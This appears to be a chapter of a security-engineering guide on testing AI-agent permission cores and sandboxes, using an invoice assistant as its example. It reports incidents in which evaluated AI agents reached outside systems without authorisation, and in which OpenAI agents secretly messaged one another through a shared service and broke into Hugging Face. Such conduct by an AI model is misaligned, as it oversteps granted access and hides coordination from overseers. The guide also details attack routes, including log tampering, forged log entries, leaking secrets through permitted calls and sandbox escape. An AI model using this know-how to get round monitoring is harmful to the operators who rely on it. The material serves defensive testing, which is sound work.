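Permissions, labels and message checks can look right in a configuration file and still fail when a module runs. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security company AIR found such a flaw in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used service for running untrusted code. Its network filter was supposed to allow connections only to approved hosts, but a program inside the sandbox could send data to other hosts. Reading the list of approved hosts would not have revealed the flaw, so a tester has to attempt a forbidden connection and watch the network.

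### Turning a manifest into test cases

A tester can derive from each line of a manifest operations that should fail and usually one that should work. The permitted operation is necessary because a core that refused everything would pass all the other tests. *From Tool Connection to Execution Control* (Liu, 2026) combines 18 attacks with 25 legitimate tasks for this reason. Some of these tasks resemble attacks, such as reading another user's note with a valid grant, which a core that checks only ownership would wrongly refuse.

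For the invoice assistant, some of the cases would be as follows.

| Permission | Should work | Should fail | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser: no network | Nothing | Connecting to a test server by name or by numerical address; looking up a name | Traffic on the host; the test server's log |
| Supplier memory: read `suppliers` | Reading one planted record | Reading `suppliers-old`; following a link that leads outside the folder | The host kernel's record of opened files |
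| Parser: publish `invoice.parsed` | Sending one valid result | Sending a ledger request; posing as the mail reader; sending a result before any attachment arrives | The messages that other modules receive |
| Ledger writer: add entries | Adding one entry | Changing or deleting it; adding it twice | The test ledger, through a separate login |
| Parser: ten seconds | Finishing in nine | Looping forever; leaving work running after the deadline | Processor time on the host |

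The most useful forbidden operations to test are those just outside a module's permissions, because a core rarely fails to block the obvious ones. Past vulnerabilities are a good source of these tests. The cap-std flaw, for example, is a reason to try unusual spellings of reserved file names. Whenever the firm repairs a fault, it should add a test that would have caught that fault.

Tests should also cover installation. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes that a runtime refuse any skill whose manifest fails verification, and reject an old signed manifest once it has received a newer one. A tester can give the core a manifest with one altered character, another with an unknown field, and a third from an earlier release. All three installations should fail.

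The parser's manifest has ten lines that set permissions or limits, including four empty lists that permit nothing. Testing three forbidden operations per line makes 36 cases. At 20 seconds each, they take 12 minutes, and five modules with manifests of similar length take an hour. The firm can run these tests automatically after every update.

### Running the cases from a hostile module

The tester replaces the parser with a probe, a module that has the parser's name, manifest and sandbox but attempts each operation on the list. Asking the language model to misbehave is a poor substitute, because a model that refuses never reaches the gate. When Liu ran 24 tasks containing hostile text with a DeepSeek model and no protection, the model achieved only four of the attackers' goals, so the other attacks would not have tested a gate.

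1. Build a copy of the assistant in a virtual machine, with the same versions and settings as the live one. Give it invented mail, a test ledger and fake credentials that contain unique values.
2. Save a snapshot of the whole machine.
3. Restore the snapshot, start the monitoring outside the agent, and start the assistant with the probe.
4. Run one case and record what changed in files, processes, network traffic and the ledger.
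5. Check separately whether the core logged the attempt.
6. Return to step 3 for the next case.

Restoring the snapshot prevents one test case from affecting another. *SeClaw* (2026), a system for testing agents, prevents the same problem by creating a new container for each task and destroying it afterwards.

The probe's own report is not enough evidence, because a core might carry out a request and then return an error, or report success without doing anything. Liu therefore scores the effect and the log separately. A record of a refusal counts only if it belongs to the current attempt and gives the caller, operation, resource, decision and reason.

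A system can also pass a set of tests because they cover too little. To detect this, the tester removes one check at a time from a copy of the core and confirms that at least one test then fails. Liu did this with 16 modified versions. The two unmodified systems, each with its own permission code, blocked all 18 attacks and completed all 25 legitimate tasks. Liu designed both the systems and the tests, so the perfect scores show mainly that the checks work as intended.

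In further experiments, Liu found a kind of leak that such cases miss. A module that had legitimately read a secret could copy it into an ordinary argument of a permitted call, and checking that call alone revealed nothing wrong. The tester should therefore also plant a unique phrase in an email and search for it in everything that leaves the assistant, much as SandScope does for MCP servers.

The write tests must not change real records. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a specification for agents' access to tools, turns writes into drafts by default, so automated tests can safely try them after every change to the system. The invoice assistant's test ledger gives the same protection.

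### Testing a skill by its effects

Testers can't get a fixed list of operations to try from a skill's text. In *SkillSentry*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) first work out what the skill's advertised job requires, then search its files for behaviour that would go beyond that. They run the same task four times, with and without the skill, in an ordinary environment and in one with a decoy, such as a credential the task does not need. If the agent takes the decoy only when the skill is on, the skill is the likely cause.

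SkillSentry counts only effects that occurred, which reduced false alarms on one benchmark. It flagged 4% of the harmless skills, while a Cisco scanner that reads the files with a language model flagged 54%. Both detected about 96% to 97% of the harmful skills. However, in one set of disguised skills, SkillSentry missed 24%.

When a test cannot trigger the suspected behaviour, SkillSentry reports it as "unresolved". Permission tests also need this third result besides pass and fail, for cases such as a probe that crashes before it reaches the network function.

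### Sixteen attacks on four agents

The most detailed comparison of this kind between real agents is a study that Pirch and colleagues completed in May 2026. They chose the most popular project in each of four groups: OpenClaw among agents with broad features, IronClaw among those focused on security, Nanobot among those with a small code base, and NemoClaw among wrappers that run an existing agent in a sandbox.

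The researchers installed each agent in its own virtual machine and restored a clean snapshot before every attack. They detected effects using eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. The monitor could initially have missed programs that an agent started through Docker, because those have a different parent process, so they extended it to follow them. They counted an attack as successful if it reached its goal in any of up to three trials.

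The agents ran with recommended default settings wherever possible. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, but its documentation recommends it, so the researchers turned it on. Five attacks started from a malicious skill and eleven from a person allowed to send the agent messages. For each agent, the table gives the number of attacks that succeeded out of those that applied.

| Category | What the attacker tried | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
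|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | Slip in an extra command; download and run more code | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users and skills | Read or change another user's data; read another skill's data; overwrite memory; list other users' accounts | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Sandboxing | Overwrite the agent's code or settings; read its system prompt, environment variables or credentials | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
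| Network filtering | Message a third person; fetch any web address | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logging | Delete log contents; evade the security audit | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Total | | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Four attacks that start from a skill did not apply to IronClaw: the downloaded code, the leak between skills, the memory overwrite and the audit evasion. Only the audit evasion did not apply to Nanobot.

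On the three agents with sandboxes, 13 of the 15 sandboxing attacks failed. The two that succeeded let an attacker change IronClaw's settings and read NemoClaw's system prompt. In the other categories, which sandboxing was not meant to stop, 23 of 28 applicable attacks on the same agents succeeded.

Stealing another user's data and sending an unauthorised message both succeeded against all four agents. Neither attack requires breaking out of a sandbox, because the agent could already read the other user's session and send messages from a chat account. The invoice assistant prevents the data theft by keeping a separate store and process for each user, and the unauthorised messages by having no module that can send messages to people. If the firm later adds such a module, its permission should specify the recipients as well as the service.

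### Why the totals don't rank the designs

Seven attacks succeeded against IronClaw and seven against Nanobot, which is 58% of the attacks that applied to IronClaw and 47% of those that applied to Nanobot. These percentages give every attack equal weight, although overwriting the agent's code is far worse than listing the accounts it talks to. They also depend on how many attacks the researchers happened to put in each category. Nanobot would probably have done worse with its sandbox off, which is how many users run it.

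NemoClaw had a weak total of 11, but it protected the host well and was the only agent to block the arbitrary web request. It could be a reasonable choice for a single user worried about damage to their computer. It failed on all five separation attacks, which matters more when several people share an assistant.

The choice of model changes the totals too. Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on OpenClaw and IronClaw with three other models.

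| Model | OpenClaw, out of 16 | IronClaw, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122b, used in the main study | 16 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 | 6 |

With GPT-5.5, fewer attacks succeeded against OpenClaw than against IronClaw, although OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default. Many attacks on OpenClaw failed because the model refused or did something else. The researchers adapted some prompts to the new models but, to save money, did not keep refining the attacks on OpenClaw. In IronClaw, GPT-5.5 returned only a redacted version of another user's secret, but it was still able to read the secret.

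Pirch and colleagues conclude that the model has little effect on many of the attacks. This fits IronClaw's results but not OpenClaw's, which ranged from 5 to 16. A cautious model can make an agent with no effective boundary look fairly safe, which is another reason to test the boundary with a probe.

*Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) also found that security depends on the model. It tested three agent platforms with five models each, and success rates ranged from 20.2% to 69.7%. NemoClaw had both the lowest rate, with Claude Opus 4.6, and the joint highest, with GPT-5.4. A security score therefore applies to one combination of platform, model, version and settings.

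Three trials are also too few to rule out an attack whose success depends on the model's behavior. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 51% chance of failing all three trials (0.8³). It takes 59 trials without a success to be 95% confident that the true success rate is below 5%. A probe needs far fewer repetitions because the gate should return the same result every time, unless a fault depends on timing.

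Pirch and colleagues also used only one message channel per agent and left out longer chains of attacks, so an agent that withstood all 16 attacks could still be vulnerable. The developers may since have fixed some of the weaknesses the researchers reported to them.

### Fuzzing host functions

Prepared test cases find only the faults that somebody thought of. Fuzzing the host functions can find others, especially if the generated calls come in the wrong order or include impossible lengths, invalid text and handles the module never received. The tester watches for crashes, memory that keeps growing and any effect the manifest doesn't allow. Each input that causes a fault becomes a permanent test case.

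Code that runs before the gate also needs fuzzing. *MCPGuard* (2026) tests whether Model Context Protocol libraries accept messages that the protocol forbids. If a library parses such a message incorrectly, the gate may approve one request while the tool carries out another.

*Weaver* (2026) shows how much computing this can take. It fuzzed the boundary between JavaScript and WebAssembly in three browser engines for about a month, running ten copies of the fuzzer at once. It found two previously unknown bugs, one of which could let an attacker run arbitrary code. That bug first appeared in the version for RISC-V processors but also affected ARM64. The firm should therefore fuzz on the processor it uses, and on a second type if it can.

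Some faults produce a wrong result without a crash. Several tools cited in *SoK*, a review of browser security, look for these faults by running the same program on different WebAssembly engines and comparing how they behave. If two engines disagree, at least one has probably compiled or run the program wrongly. The firm can leave this work to the engine's developers.

### Keeping proofs current

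A proof covers a particular version of the code, as Wasmtime's developers found when their compiler had changed in ways its verified model didn't reflect. The build system should record the hash of the source that each proof covers and run the verifier on every change. A release should fail if its proof fails or nobody ran it. The build system should also record each proof's assumptions, such as processor type and compiler settings, because changing one can invalidate the proof even if the code stays the same.

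Few agent builders will prove a whole core correct, but they could more realistically prove the function that compares a requested path with the permitted folder. It is short, has no side effects and has a clear requirement: it must never approve a path outside the folder. If a proof is too much work, the builder can test the same requirement on millions of generated paths, including some with links.

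### Searching for flaws with language models

Language models have made it much cheaper to search for unknown flaws. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested several on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra gained the required control in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

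The network had no human defenders and the models ran without their usual safeguards, so the result does not show that they could defeat a well-monitored organisation. It does show that a passing result can quickly go out of date, because the network would have looked secure if AISI had tested only GPT-5.6 Sol. These models can escape sandboxes too. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working escape from the browser's sandbox.

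The firm should repeat its search whenever a much stronger model becomes available. It can give the model the core's source code, the manifests and a test copy of the assistant, and accept a reported flaw once a probe reproduces it. A search that finds nothing is weaker evidence, since serious flaws remained in Wasmtime after a search had stopped finding any. The model doing the search also needs a sandbox, which someone has to test first.

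### Test environments with open boundaries

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left them with an open connection. They did not have to break any isolation to reach the internet.

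Meta, Google and OpenAI also disclosed incidents in tests that Irregular oversaw. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, Irregular's chief executive blames isolation controls that were not set up as intended, and calls the fix "very straightforward". He has published few technical details, so outsiders cannot fully check his account.

Anthropic found unauthorised access in only six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. An operator who waits for a model to misuse an open connection can therefore miss that connection for months. A probe that tried to contact a test server would have found it at once. Operators also cannot rely on victims to report the access, since neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything.

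In the main OpenAI incident, by contrast, agents did break through controls. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents in separate sandboxes could all use one internal service for installing software. They used it to leave messages for one another, although most were supposed to work alone. Flaws in the service also gave them internet access, and in July they broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had rebuilt the service a few days before the break-in, which erased the messages, but the agents soon found another way to leave new ones there.

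A shared service can connect two modules even if neither manifest mentions the other. To test for this, one probe writes a unique phrase everywhere it can, and a second probe in another module searches for the phrase. In the invoice assistant, likely places to find it are a shared temporary folder, a package cache and files stored with the model provider.

OpenAI also had warnings. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who led the response in July did not know about this. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. For the clearest violations, such as a connection from a module with no network permission, the core should stop the module first and let a person decide whether to restart it. OpenAI lists regular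 automated security testing among its changes since the incident.

Expert review of a design does not rule out mistakes in its configuration. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the architecture of AISI's simulated network, but Help Net Security reported that a misconfigured router let the models pose as machines inside the network and skip part of the intended route.

### Logs that a module cannot alter

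Investigators rely on the log after an incident, so an attacker has good reason to change it. Pirch and colleagues managed to tamper with the logs of OpenClaw, IronClaw and NemoClaw, but not Nanobot's. They note that most agents write their logs to an ordinary file that a malicious skill or tool can overwrite. Linux can mark a file as append-only, which lets a program add entries but not change old ones. An attacker with administrator rights can remove that mark, so the firm still needs the copy of the latest hash on a separate server.

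The probe should try to overwrite, shorten, rename and delete the log. It should also send a supplier name containing a line break, to check whether the text after the break appears as a separate, false entry. Another test is a module that makes requests until the log fills the disk. The core should then stop the module, because silently dropping entries would let an attacker keep a request out of the log by sending thousands of others.

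Afterwards, the tester compares the log with what the outside monitor recorded. If the probe made 30 forbidden requests and the log contains 29 refusals, one request took a route that the core does not record. The tester should also search the log for the fake credentials, because attackers could steal real keys from a log that records credentials.

During normal operation the firm may have no outside monitor, but it can use the accounting system as an independent record. If the ledger gained 30 entries on Tuesday and the core logged 29, something added an entry without going through the core.

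Scanning a module for dangerous code cannot replace a log of what the module did. OpenClaw's security audit includes such a scan, but Pirch and colleagues found that it recognised one dangerous kind of call only when the programmer had written it in a particular way. A scan like this can still catch careless code.

### A checklist for judging a system

The evidence for each item should include the exact versions and settings tested, because results from an older release may no longer hold. If the builder cannot produce this evidence, the reviewer should mark the item "unresolved".

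| What to establish | Evidence that would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| The builder knows which code each guarantee depends on | A list of trusted components for each guarantee, with versions and sizes |
| Every tool runs in its approved sandbox | A list of all running processes, including MCP servers, matched against the core's register |
| The sandbox engine and kernel are up to date | Installed versions compared with current security notices, and proof that the core recompiled its stored modules |
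| The core enforces every line of every manifest | Results of permitted and forbidden cases, with the outside monitor's records |
| The tests can detect a missing check | At least one failed case for each check that the tester removed |
| The core rejects altered, outdated and unreadable manifests | Failed test installations and their log entries |
| No module can get around the network filter | Captured traffic from a probe that ignored the proxy settings |
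| Modules and users cannot reach one another's data | A search for planted phrases from other modules and other user accounts |
| Modules hold no credentials that they do not need | A search of each module's memory, files and environment for planted keys |
| The model cannot loosen its own limits | A list of every tool that changes settings, and refused attempts to use them |
| The firm knows how often hostile documents succeed | The success rate, with the model version, the number of trials and the attacks used |
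| Memory keeps the source of important values | One test bank account, traced from the document to a person's confirmation |
| People notice bad requests for approval | The share of planted bad requests that they refused during normal work |
| Withdrawn permissions stop working | A drill in which the operator withdrew a permission from a running module, and the module's next request failed |
| The firm can undo false entries | A drill that found and reversed everything based on one hostile document |
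| No module can change the log or avoid it | Failed attempts to alter it, and a match between the log and the outside monitor |
| Somebody acts on alerts | The time between a test alert and the moment the module stopped |

The firm should keep the assistant away from the real ledger and mailbox until it has evidence that manifest enforcement, the network filter and credential handling work. The firm can work on most of the remaining items during a trial period, while the bookkeeper checks every entry against the original invoice.
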